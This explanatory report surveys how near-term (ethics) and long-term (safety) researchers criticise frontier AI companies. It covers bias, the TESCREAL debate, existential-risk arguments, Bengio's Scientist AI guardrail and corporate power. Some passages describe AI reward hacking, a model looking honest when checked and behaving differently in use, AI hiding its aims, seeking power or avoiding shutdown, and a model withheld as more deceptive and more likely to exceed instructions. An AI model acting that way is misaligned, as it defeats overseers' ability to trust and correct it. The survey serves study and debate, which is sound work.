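# How near-term and long-term AI researchers criticise the direction and pace of frontier AI companies

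## The two groups of critics and the decisions they dispute

Frontier AI companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The leading three are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their models converse, write software and increasingly carry out long tasks on their own. Two groups of researchers criticise the direction these companies have taken. Near-term researchers, often called the AI ethics community, prioritise the harms AI causes now, such as discrimination, surveillance and the mistreatment of the workers who label its training data. Long-term researchers, or the AI safety community, prioritise the catastrophes that more capable AI could cause, including human extinction.

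Four decisions make up that direction. The first is what to build. The companies could make many narrow tools, each for one job such as reading X-rays, but the leading developers have chosen general systems. Anthropic (2021), announcing an early funding round, gave its goal as "more capable, general, and reliable AI systems". The second is how fast to go, which means deciding how much computing power to buy, how long to test a model before release and whether to hold it back when the tests go badly. The third is who decides. For now that is mostly executives, boards and investors, though legislatures have begun to claim a role. The fourth is what limits to set, including which uses a company refuses to serve and what finding would make it stop.

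Developers currently set their own limits through the safety frameworks they publish. In these, a company names the capabilities it considers dangerous, sets a threshold for each and commits to safeguards if a model crosses one. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, point out that companies design these frameworks internally, without consulting the public, and that the results are very similar. They cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of control over the AI itself. Most have no threshold for discrimination, so a model could serve Black users worse in housing or employment, on any scale, without triggering any safeguards. Silva and Oduro found two exceptions, from the chip maker NVIDIA and the Canadian developer Cohere, neither of which is among the leading three.

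In practice the four decisions overlap. A threshold that halts training is a limit that also slows development, and whoever is allowed to waive it really decides whether training continues.

### Near-term researchers

Near-term research grew out of the study of software that already judged people. The abstract of *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*, a 2014 workshop at the leading conference NeurIPS, lists employment, health care, education and policing among the areas where machine learning had begun to make consequential decisions. The findings that made the field well known came a few years later. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial face-analysis programs and found that the programs misidentified the gender of darker-skinned women up to 34.7% of the time, compared with at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues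 found that an algorithm American hospitals used to pick patients for extra care under-referred Black patients. It used the predicted cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for how ill the patient was, and the health system had been spending less on Black patients who were just as ill.

The hospital case shows why near-term researchers tend to distrust purely technical repairs. The software predicted costs accurately enough, but the trouble came from its makers' choice of what to predict and from the unequal society that supplied the data. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, list the remedies the field prefers: a say in design for the people affected, institutional governance and strong regulators. When near-term researchers examine a frontier model, they typically ask whose writing the company took to train it, what it paid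 the people who cleaned the data, whom the model misjudges and how those people can appeal.

The 2014 workshop grew into the near-term group's main conference, now called FAccT, for fairness, accountability and transparency. It first met at New York University's law school in February 2018. One prize-winning paper that year studied software that scores calls to a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Google and Facebook's research arm helped pay for the event, according to an ACM FAccT press release, so the near-term group has had its own ties to the industry it criticises.

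Some of its institutions have since cut those ties. Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker founded the AI Now Institute at New York University in November 2017 to study AI's social implications, as NYU Tandon's *New Artificial Intelligence Research Institute Launches* reported. It has operated independently since mid-2022, accepts no corporate money and now works mainly on policy. Its staff testified before committees of both houses of the US Congress in 2026, and a notice titled *AI Now Is Hiring a Local Policy Researcher/Land Use Expert* suggests that its interests have spread from biased algorithms to land use. Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) in December 2021, a year after her disputed departure from Google, to do AI research outside the large technology companies.

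### Long-term researchers

Long-term research began with arguments about machines that did not yet exist and built most of its institutions outside academia, as Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* recounts. The field's two founding thinkers are Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who published *Superintelligence* in 2014.

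Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most mental tasks, though researchers dispute the definition. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people at nearly all of those tasks. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. In Bostrom's best-known example, someone gives a superintelligence the goal of making paperclips, and it converts the Earth, including people, into paperclips because nothing in the goal protects anything else. According to Roytburg and Miller, Bostrom believes preventive work has to come first because the possible outcomes, good or bad, are so extreme, while Yudkowsky believes any superintelligence built with current methods would escape control and cause human extinction.

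Researchers call that preventive work alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what people intend. Near-term researchers use the word too, but they ask whose intentions count. Roytburg and Miller describe this as the difference between a problem of control and a problem of justice.

What turned the philosophy into a research programme was a 2016 agenda by six researchers from Google Brain, Stanford, Berkeley and OpenAI. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, set out five problems and illustrated each with an imaginary office-cleaning robot:

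- The robot knocks over a vase because that lets it clean faster (negative side effects).
- Rewarded for seeing no mess, it switches off its own vision (reward hacking).
- It must handle a stray phone differently from a sweet wrapper, but it cannot ask a person about every object (scalable oversight).
- It experiments with mopping and puts a wet mop in an electrical outlet (safe exploration).
- It learned its habits in an office and now works on a factory floor, where they are dangerous (distributional shift).

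Little in this agenda depends on superintelligence. Amodei and colleagues thought it unnecessary to invoke extreme scenarios and likely to lead to imprecise speculation, though they expected the five problems to matter more as AI grew more capable. They also said they strongly supported work on fairness and privacy. They defined an accident broadly, as harmful and unexpected results from a system designed for a particular task. The hospital algorithm fits that definition quite well, because its makers wanted to find the sickest patients but gave it an objective that led it to select the most expensive ones.

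The group's money and many of its recruits came through effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good using evidence and calculation. Many of its members also believe in longtermism, the view that effects on the far future deserve great moral weight. On this view, slightly reducing the chance of extinction can do more good than most other work, because extinction would prevent all future lives as well as end all present ones. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues describe a typical recruit as a computer science student who reads *Superintelligence*, spends time on the movement's web forums, resolves to reduce the risks from AI, and then takes a job at a company that builds large language models.

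The movement's largest funder of AI work reasoned in a similar way. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million over three years, and its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI General Support* (2017) justifies the grant less by what the money would pay for than by the chance to influence OpenAI's approach to safety and governance. The funder argued that if transformative AI came within twenty years, a company at the leading edge would probably have far more influence than any organisation that only studied the risks. In line with this argument, it gave Yudkowsky's institute an eighth as much, $3.75 million over three years, according to its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*.

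The ties were also personal. Open Philanthropy disclosed that the OpenAI researchers Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who had both co-written the 2016 agenda, were its technical advisors and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The Amodeis later left OpenAI and founded Anthropic with several colleagues. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and long-standing funder of work on existential risk, led the $124 million round that Anthropic announced in 2021. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune funded Open Philanthropy, also took part. Anthropic's next round was led by Sam Bankman-Fried, then the movement's most famous donor and the head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which later collapsed. Long-term researchers who criticise OpenAI or Anthropic are therefore often criticising former colleagues, or companies that their own funders helped to start.

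### Why the labels mislead

The terms "near-term" and "long-term" no longer match the timing of the harms each group studies. Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that campaigns on catastrophic risks, said in a 2023 interview quoted by Silva and Oduro, "Extinction is not something in the very distant future". In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10%. Meanwhile, many near-term researchers study slow change. A data centre occupies land and draws on its town's water for decades, and a hiring algorithm can deepen an inequality that persists after its developers have died.

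Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, saw the trouble early. They found that writers used the two terms to run together at least four separate questions about what a researcher works on:

- Capabilities: does the work concern today's AI systems or much more advanced ones?
- Impacts: does it look at immediate effects on society or at effects much further off?
- Certainty: does it stay with well-understood problems or take on speculative ones?
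- Extremity: does it consider harms of every size or give priority to the very largest?

Each of the four scales is a matter of degree, and a researcher can be at one end of one scale and the opposite end of another. Prunkl and Whittlestone place Crawford's AI Now in the corner for current systems and immediate impacts, and they quote a 2016 article in which Crawford called fears of existential risk a distraction from AI's "very real problems". Bostrom's *Superintelligence* is at the opposite end of all four scales. Dario Amodei is harder to place. The agenda he helped to write in 2016 used existing techniques, preferred practical problems to speculative ones and gave no special priority to the largest harms. That puts it nearer to Crawford than to Bostrom on at least three of the scales, yet it became a founding text of the long-term group. Prunkl and Whittlestone's own work is on the long-run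 effects of fairly ordinary AI, which neither label describes, and they chose that area because few others worked on it.

This confusion has caused misunderstandings. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni argued against Bostrom by citing a survey in which few experts expected superhuman AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument did not depend on it coming soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the two sides actually disagreed about how important it was to work on the risks of superhuman AI and whether anyone could usefully do so yet. They suspect that much of the wider divide comes from a similar trade-off between importance and feasibility, since the most extreme harms are usually the ones researchers understand least. Moral views also play a part, since someone who believes the worst-off should be helped first will probably study discrimination regardless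 of the forecasts.

The alternative names, "AI ethics" and "AI safety", are not much better. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) observe in *What Is AI Safety?* that many definitions limit "AI safety" to catastrophes, while others extend it to any harm that AI causes. On the wider definition, most of FAccT's programme would count as AI safety. Johnson (2026) uses the two names for convenience in *Measuring the Machine* but warns that their borders are fluid. She traces the split to different ideas of what it means to know an AI system. Safety researchers tend to treat a model as a device whose outputs they can score, while ethics researchers tend to treat it as part of the society that made it and uses it. This difference explains much about the two groups' methods, but less about why they rank the dangers differently.

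Labels also encourage caricatures, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) describe two in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*: that every safety researcher is a committed longtermist, and that ethics researchers deny what AI can do. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who also co-authored *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), has proposed a distinction that fits neither stereotype. It is between "decisive" existential risks, in which one abrupt event causes the catastrophe, and "accumulative" ones, in which smaller harms build up and weaken a society until it can no longer recover. On the accumulative account, the harms that near-term researchers document could themselves lead to catastrophe.

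Some prominent critics belong to neither group. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have spent years exposing AI products that do not work, which resembles near-term research, but they also write at length about catastrophic risk, mostly to dispute it. They regard AI as a "normal technology" that will change society over decades, much as electricity did. Narayanan is nevertheless a senior adviser to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), as are Russell and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the best-known researchers warning of extinction. Kapoor co-wrote *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) with Deborah Raji, known for her audits of facial recognition, and Heidy Khlaaf, AI Now's chief AI scientist. Working with both groups is unusual, since their researchers seldom write papers together.

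The labels are still worth keeping, but only to show what a critic puts first. From here on, "near-term researcher" means someone who gives priority to the harms AI does now, even if their work follows those harms over decades, and "long-term researcher" means someone who puts catastrophe or extinction first, even if they expect it next year. This report does not apply either label to Narayanan and Kapoor.

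## The goal of building general or superhuman AI

The term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) began as a complaint that AI had become too narrow. IBM's Deep Blue, for example, beat the world chess champion in 1997 but could do nothing else. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute recalls in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* that some computer scientists wanted to return to the older aim of a broadly capable, humanlike machine. Some of the world's richest companies now pursue that aim. Many researchers in both groups want them to give it up, near-term researchers mostly because they think AGI is a poorly chosen goal, and long-term researchers because they fear the companies will achieve it.

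### A target without a definition or a test

OpenAI publicly defines AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. In December 2024 reporters found that it had also agreed a different definition with Microsoft, under which OpenAI would reach AGI once its systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) cite the mismatch as a sign of wider confusion. In machine learning, they count eight meanings of "generality" alone, including doing many kinds of task, coping with tasks absent from the training data, and producing results that surprise people.

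Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that the shared term "AGI" hides conflicts over values, because researchers talk as if they had a common goal and nobody has to defend the choice of which abilities to build or for whom. They think disputed terms can be useful, as when arguments about the meaning of privacy and fairness bring conflicting values into the open.

An obvious reply is to define AGI more precisely. In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers proposed graded levels of AGI, modelled on the levels engineers use for self-driving cars. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues concede that such work may avoid some of the problems they describe. They still object that a single unifying goal displaces other worthwhile ones, and that the term now attracts too much hype for careful definitions to fix. Their concession weakens this part of the case, because the lack of a definition is, alone, only a reason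 to be more precise, and a company could accept that criticism without changing what it builds.

*The TESCREAL Bundle*, a 2024 paper by Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres on the beliefs behind the pursuit of AGI, calls the resulting systems "unscoped and thus unsafe" (quoted in Jaiswal, 2025). It argues that engineers can test a product only if they have some idea of what it is for and the conditions it will be used in. If the makers say their system can do anything, testers have no list of uses to check and no way to tell users which ones to avoid. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call this "generality debt", by analogy with the technical debt that programmers build up when they take shortcuts. Developers put off deciding what the tool is for, which makes the work harder later.

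Gebru's main example is Whisper, an OpenAI model that transcribes and translates speech. In an interview published by the AI Now Institute in early 2026, she said that older speech recognisers misheard words but did not make up whole passages, as Whisper does. In one case, Whisper transcribed a remark about someone wearing a necklace as a sentence about a "terror knife" and a killing. Doctors have used Whisper to write up patients' notes, and nobody can correct a transcript if the recording has not been kept.

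The example supports only part of Gebru's argument. Transcription is a fairly well-defined job, and people could identify the made-up text in Whisper's output because a recording has a correct transcript. The problem seems to come more from how the model generates text than from the lack of a defined purpose. Her argument is stronger for chatbots, which take any input and can produce any output. A defender of general models could answer that a hospital can test one on its own notes before adopting it. But then each hospital has to do work the developer skipped, and nobody tests the uses that people come up with themselves.

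Near-term researchers also object to the resources needed to build general AI. Jaiswal summarises Gebru and Torres's complaint that systems on this scale use a great deal of energy and need datasets too large for their makers to document or even understand, while poorer communities bear much of the damage. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues add that even top universities cannot afford the computing, which leaves companies to set the field's goals. Cheaper models would meet some of these objections, but not Gebru's main one, which is to all-purpose systems themselves. When the Chinese company DeepSeek produced a strong model with fewer resources, she welcomed the ingenuity but was disappointed that it was another large language model.

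### The TESCREAL thesis

Gebru and Torres also tried to explain why anyone would want such a machine. Their answer is a bundle of seven overlapping movements, whose initials spell TESCREAL:

- **Transhumanism** favours using technology to enhance human beings radically.
- **Extropianism** was the first organised transhumanist movement, in the early 1990s.
- **Singularitarianism** expects machines to improve themselves until they far surpass people.
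- **Cosmism**, in its modern form, looks forward to settling space and re-engineering the universe.
- **Rationalism** here means the community around Eliezer Yudkowsky that tries to reason and decide better.
- **Effective altruism** and **longtermism** are the movements that supplied much of the long-term group's money and many of its recruits.

The historical claim is the most contentious. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* traces the values behind AGI to twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics through transhumanism, which eugenicists of that period developed. Early eugenicists wanted to improve the population by controlling who had children, while later ones hoped to do it within a generation through genetic engineering and other technologies. Gebru and Torres see the same urge in the plan to build a superior being, and they argue that racist and ableist attitudes and a fixation on IQ carried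 over too.

Ozy Brennan's article *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* appeared in *Asterisk*, a magazine with ties to effective altruism. Brennan sees some use in the idea of TESCREAL because it identifies common ground that an outsider might miss. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research, while the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen thinks delaying it will lead to deaths, yet both assume that AI will transform the future and that minds descended from ours should spread through space. But Brennan accuses Torres of treating anyone who holds one of the TESCREAL beliefs as if they held them all. An effective altruist can worry about AI and have no interest in transhumanism or space. Brennan also thinks the main disagreement is about facts, because people who expect AI to threaten extinction within thirty years will worry about it whether or not they accept longtermism.

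Gebru and Torres defend the grouping by pointing to the people the movements share. In a 2023 Truthdig conversation, *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres explained that they coined the acronym because the same names kept appearing in several movements. Nick Bostrom, for example, was a transhumanist who took part in the extropian movement and helped to found longtermism. Gebru added that the members attend the same conferences and that the same billionaires fund them. On this account, the "doomers" and the enthusiasts want much the same future but disagree about how likely disaster is along the way. Their paper also acknowledges that many people who work on AGI do not share these beliefs.

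That answer makes a reasonable case for a shared social world. It does less to support the argument against AGI, because the history of an idea cannot settle whether the idea is good. Gebru said in the same conversation that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, had been outside the bundle and then changed his mind about extinction quite suddenly. Bengio's reasons have to be judged on their merits, whoever persuaded him. Likewise, the strength of the argument about testing does not depend on whether eugenicists ever thought about intelligent machines.

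### Why long-term researchers fear success

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published the bleakest version of the long-term case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, argue along similar lines but are much less certain of the outcome. Both versions depend on four premises:

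1. The companies intend to build AI that surpasses people at almost everything and can plan and act by itself.
2. Nobody knows how to make such a system pursue the goals its makers intend.
3. A system with other goals would have reason to avoid shutdown and gather power, and it would be able to do so.
4. People could not undo the failure afterwards.

Yudkowsky and Soares trace the trouble with AI systems' goals to how developers make them, describing modern AI as grown rather than crafted. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the outputs score well, but nobody chooses the motives that result. They compare this with evolution, which gave people a taste for sugar because sugar supplied energy. People then invented sucralose, which satisfies that taste with almost no calories.

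Bengio and colleagues distinguish two ways an AI can go wrong. In goal misspecification, the AI exploits a loophole in its instructions, like the cleaning robot in the 2016 agenda that switches off its vision. In goal misgeneralisation, the instructions are fine but the AI learns a slightly different goal that produces the same behaviour in training. A model that has learned to look honest when people are checking would pass every test and then behave differently in use. The concern here is whether good behaviour in a test predicts anything about later behaviour, while near-term researchers doubt the tests because nobody knows which uses to cover.

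An AI could seek power without malice, because staying switched on and having more resources help with almost any goal. While an AI is weaker than people, its best strategy may be to cooperate and hide its aims. Bengio and colleagues think this cooperation would last only as long as there was a balance of power. They compare superhuman agents to an invasive species, which competes with native species for the same niche and often displaces them.

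Yudkowsky and Soares argue that making superhuman AI safe is unlike ordinary engineering because developers can experiment only on systems too weak to take over, but their methods have to work on the first one strong enough to do so. They compare it to launching a space probe, which engineers cannot recall for repairs.

Even long-term researchers could dispute that last step. It is most convincing if AI becomes uncontrollable fairly suddenly. Bengio and colleagues suspect that there may be no definite "AGI moment" and that risk may instead rise steadily as abilities such as hacking and persuasion improve. A gradual rise would give developers smaller failures to learn from, though the lessons might not carry over to stronger systems. Researchers also disagree about how much evidence experiments on current models provide on this question.

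The difference in confidence leads to different proposals. Yudkowsky and Soares are almost certain that superhuman AI would cause extinction, so they want the world to stop trying to build it. Bengio and colleagues say that nobody can estimate the likelihood well, but that a possible catastrophe of this size calls for precaution. Bengio signed the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence and is also trying to design safer AI.

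### Two different replacements

Some organisations already practise Gebru's alternative on a small scale. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, collects speech recordings to help revive the Māori language, and people have been keen to contribute. When an American company asked to license the data, Te Hiku refused because it believes everything it does must serve the Māori people first. Gebru also works with Lesan, which builds tools for Ethiopian languages, and Ghana NLP, which does the same for Ghanaian languages. Each organisation curates its own data and trains small models.

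These small organisations struggle to survive. After Meta announced a translation model for two hundred languages, fifty-five of them African, potential investors told some of the organisations to close, saying Facebook had solved the problem. Customers told them to come back when they covered more languages. Gebru's remedy, which she described to the AI Now Institute, is a federation whose members would share data and offer customers a single interface, so that a buyer who needed both Ghanaian and Ethiopian languages could deal with one supplier. Members could also share computers. DAIR calculated that a computing cluster with a one-time cost of $400,000 would replace cloud services costing almost $2 million a year.

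Bengio's alternative is Scientist AI, which he is developing at LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal where he is scientific director. It would still be general, but it would not be an agent, which he defines as a system that acts on the world to achieve goals. It would only estimate how likely statements are to be true. People could use it to generate hypotheses, or as a guardrail that checks what other AI systems propose to do and blocks dangerous actions.

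Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe how this would work. The system begins with a prior, P₀, which assigns probabilities to statements before it has seen any evidence. It then takes in a dataset, Dₙ, and aims for the posterior, Pₙ(·) = P₀(· | Dₙ), the probabilities a perfectly consistent reasoner would hold after seeing the data. The trained predictor, Q, approximates this posterior by estimating Pₙ(y | x), the probability that a statement y is true given a context x.

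Two features are meant to stop the system from acquiring goals. First, its training data attributes claims to their sources. If a blogger writes that a drug cures migraine, the dataset records that a blogger made this claim on a certain date and leaves the system to estimate whether the drug works. The system therefore learns to explain human wishes and opinions, whereas an ordinary language model learns to imitate them. Second, training never rewards an answer for its effects on the world, so the system gets no reward for flattering or misleading anyone.

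A guardrail then checks each answer before release. It compares the odds of a specified harm if the system answers with the odds if it stays silent:

log[p₁ / (1 − p₁)] − log[p₀ / (1 − p₀)] > α

Here p₁ is the probability of harm with the answer, p₀ is the probability of harm without it, and α is a threshold that people set. If an answer raised the probability from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, its natural logarithm would rise by about 2.3. If that rise exceeded α, the system would withhold the answer.

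A dangerous answer would pass this check only if the predictor consistently understated harm across many separate questions. Bengio and colleagues argue that such predictors are extremely rare among those that training could produce, and that nothing in the training favours them. They prove that, if these assumptions hold, training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor.

The proof covers less than the name "safe by design" might suggest. It does not cover honest mistakes or deliberate misuse. Bengio and colleagues state what the reading step must achieve but give no finished algorithm for it. Because the guardrail relies on the predictor's own estimates, it cannot catch a hazard that the data do not reveal.

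A user could also easily turn such a system into an agent by asking which action would best achieve a goal, carrying it out, reporting what happened and asking again. Bengio's 2025 paper acknowledges this and proposes preventing it through security and law. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) adds that the institute is working on agentic extensions, which the proof does not cover. The essay *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI* predicts that the design will have the same alignment failures as agents.

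### Three systems under both tests

A model that only proposes molecules for new drugs meets the near-term demand for a defined task, because its purpose is clear and chemists can test its suggestions in a laboratory. Near-term researchers would still ask whose medical data it was trained on and whose diseases it would help treat. Long-term researchers have little to fear from it, since it makes no plans and takes no actions. In a 2023 article for *Time*, Yudkowsky said that he might exempt AI trained only on biology and biotechnology from a ban, provided it never started talking or planning. But a narrow purpose and a lack of agency don't prevent people from misusing a model. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues reported that they had altered a drug-discovery model, which normally avoided toxic molecules, so that it would generate them. In under six hours it produced 40,000 candidates, including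 the nerve agent VX.

A speech tool for a small language raises fewer worries. Speakers can count its errors, and if they own the data they can decide who uses it. Long-term researchers have no reason to object. It is unclear whether a local model would work better than a large multilingual one, which can carry over patterns from bigger languages and may outperform a local model that has little data. Gebru says that the giant models give many people worse tools, but her evidence is mostly about investors and customers who abandoned small developers. The accuracy of each kind of model will vary by language.

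A general autonomous agent fails both tests. If a company sold one that could browse the web, write software, spend money and hire people, nobody could list all its uses in advance, and when it harmed someone, the developer and the customer could each blame the other. It would also combine broad knowledge, freedom to act and the pursuit of goals, which Bengio and colleagues want to keep apart. They suggest weakening at least one of the three by narrowing what the AI knows, restricting what it can do or limiting how far ahead it can plan.

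Near-term and long-term researchers agree about agents, but not about all other systems. Scientist AI would have no goals, but it would answer questions on any subject, so Gebru's objection to all-purpose machines applies to it almost unchanged. Long-term researchers could judge a police face-recognition system safe because it has one narrow task and could not take over anything, but near-term researchers have spent years opposing such systems.

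### What the companies answer

The companies' leaders defend the goal mainly by citing the benefits they expect from it. In 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, accepted that AI would need a lot of energy but said its contribution to the climate alone would "far outweigh the energy costs". In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a 2025 position paper for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Müller and Spielkamp quote this as an example of trusting a future technology to repair present damage. They ask what happens if AI-designed fusion power arrives too late, or if it supplies energy but does nothing for towns whose water the data centres use.

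Results from 2026 have strengthened the companies' case. Retraction Watch reported in October that OpenAI had posted manuscripts by an unreleased model with solutions to, or progress on, 372 mathematics problems. In December, Anthropic published a proof, found by an internal Claude model, that settled the invariant subspace problem, which mathematicians had worked on for decades. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports a test in which a diagnostic system built on general language models was right in 83% of very hard simulated cases, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials.

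It is now hard to argue that general models produce only poor tools. The argument about testing is less affected, because these were well-defined tasks with answers to compare against, which is what near-term researchers ask for. Mathematicians can check a proof, and Microsoft's cases had known diagnoses. The same results alarm long-term researchers because, although they make the benefits more credible, they also suggest that the companies are getting closer to the systems those researchers fear.

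### Whether anyone has to build it

Supporters sometimes treat AGI as inevitable. In January 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that his company was confident it knew how to build AGI. Müller and Spielkamp call this technological determinism. They argue that it turns a guess about the future into a fixed assumption that limits every other choice, so governments ask how to align superintelligence when they could be asking what kinds of AI their citizens want.

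Long-term researchers also reject the idea that general or superhuman AI is inevitable, though Müller and Spielkamp accuse many of them of encouraging it. Bengio and colleagues write that people can choose not to build superintelligent agents, or can wait until they know how to make them safe. They think competition between companies and countries makes this restraint hard, and that only global coordination will solve the problem. Yudkowsky and Soares are encouraged that governments have so far avoided a nuclear war many people once expected.

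The two groups disagree more about whether the goal can be reached. In November 2026 Gebru told the podcast host Gil Duran that she finds herself assuring reporters that "magical machine gods don't exist". When they ask how she knows, she replies that she is not the person they should be asking (Duran, 2026, *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)*). She evidently thinks the burden of proof lies with those who promise such a machine. Bengio and colleagues, by contrast, wrote in 2025 that AI was approaching human level at many tasks and showed little sign of slowing down.

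Some of this disagreement comes from the missing definition. The long-term argument requires only a system that is enough better than people at planning, persuasion, hacking and research to win a conflict with them, not an all-knowing machine, which may well be impossible. Gebru could therefore be right about godlike machines but wrong about this less capable system. If superhuman AI turned out to be impossible, the long-term case against the goal would largely disappear, but her objections to the companies' direction would still hold because the companies would already have used the data, labour and energy.

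## Private control over decisions that affect everyone

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after alignment tests showed that the model was more deceptive than earlier models and more likely to exceed its instructions. Jackson (2026) praised the decision in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, but was alarmed that OpenAI was the one making it. Some customers were already promising to switch to Anthropic, and a rival under the same pressure might have released the model anyway.

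Critics in both groups worry about private control over these decisions, whatever they think of AGI as a goal. Their concern has three parts: the people affected never consented, power and wealth are concentrating in a few companies, and the executives answer to almost no one. A remedy for one can fail to address the others. Splitting OpenAI into ten companies, for instance, would reduce concentration, but the public still could not remove any of the ten boards.

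### Consent, concentration and accountability

Long-term researchers object that AI companies expose people to a risk of catastrophe without their consent, and that nobody can opt out. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026, wrote in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) that AI companies were on track to "impose an unprecedented level of risk on society". Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that his former colleague Jacob Coxon resigned soon afterwards and made a similar charge. If these researchers are right, people who have never used a chatbot bear as much of the risk as the engineers who build chatbots.

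The near-term version starts with harms to particular people. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* cites documents Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public, in which the company acknowledged that regular use of its product could affect mental health and cognitive development in ways that nobody yet fully understands. Customers choose to use the product, but people whose benefits claims or job applications go through an AI system usually have no choice. Kate Brennan, Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute refer to these people in *Artificial Power* (2025) when they write that AI is "being used on us" as well as by us.

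Critics object to concentration partly because competing costs so much. Anthropic has agreed to buy $475 billion of computing over the next decade, according to The New Republic, and few organisations could commit as much. BusinessDay, summarising *Artificial Power*, reports that dominance now comes less from having the best model than from controlling computing power, data and the channels through which products reach users. A start-up with a better model would still have to rent computers, quite possibly from a company that sells a competing model.

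Near-term critics tend to focus on accountability after a harm. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had taken without permission. Furlong (2025) notes in *$1.5 Billion Speed Bump* that the company raised $13 billion at a valuation of $183 billion in the week the settlement was first proposed, so the penalty was less than 1% of its value. Long-term critics want someone to be able to stop a company before it causes harm, since nobody can collect damages after an extinction. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin attacks a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating. Under the bill, the government could halt the training of a model only by proving an imminent risk in court, and each order would expire after 45 days.

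### The argument about legitimacy

Together the complaints support an argument about who has the right to decide:

1. Frontier AI developers make decisions that put serious risks and costs on people outside the company.
2. Many of those people have not agreed to this and cannot opt out.
3. Nobody should hold that kind of power over others unless the people affected have authorised it, or can at least hold the decision-makers to account.
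4. The market, the companies' own structures and present law do not give people that control.

It follows that the developers' power over these decisions is illegitimate, even if they use it well. This is why Jackson could approve of what OpenAI did and still object to OpenAI making the decision.

Near-term researchers support the first premise with harms they have already documented, which they stress fall mainly on people with little power. Long-term researchers point instead to the size and permanence of a possible catastrophe.

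The third premise is a moral claim that institutions must be able to restrain the people making the decisions. It cannot require everyone's individual consent, because that would rule out roads and most medicines. Most people accept that car makers put pedestrians at risk without asking them, for example, because elected governments set safety standards and courts award damages.

A defender of the companies will probably do best to attack the fourth premise. Courts do hear cases against AI developers, and several American states require them to publish safety plans and report incidents. The companies also say they want more oversight. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) reports that an Anthropic spokesperson told the Associated Press the company had called for regulation for several years, and that OpenAI representatives argued for independent auditors if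 the government would not regulate. So the companies are not beyond all control. But OpenAI appears to have decided by itself in the Astra case, and calling for regulation does not give anyone else a say until a law passes.

Giving the decisions to a government would not fully resolve the objection either. American voters would have some control over American companies, but people in Ghana or Chile would still bear the risks without a vote.

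### Concentrated power as a harm and as a hazard

Many near-term researchers consider concentrated power harmful even when the technology works. The AI Now Institute argues that companies and public agencies often increase inequality when they use AI in workplaces, government systems and social services. It also argues that talk of AGI and competition between nations hides how much power a few firms are gaining. These researchers would object to one company running a country's hiring, welfare offices and news feeds even if its software never made a mistake, because citizens would have lost control of institutions they depend on.

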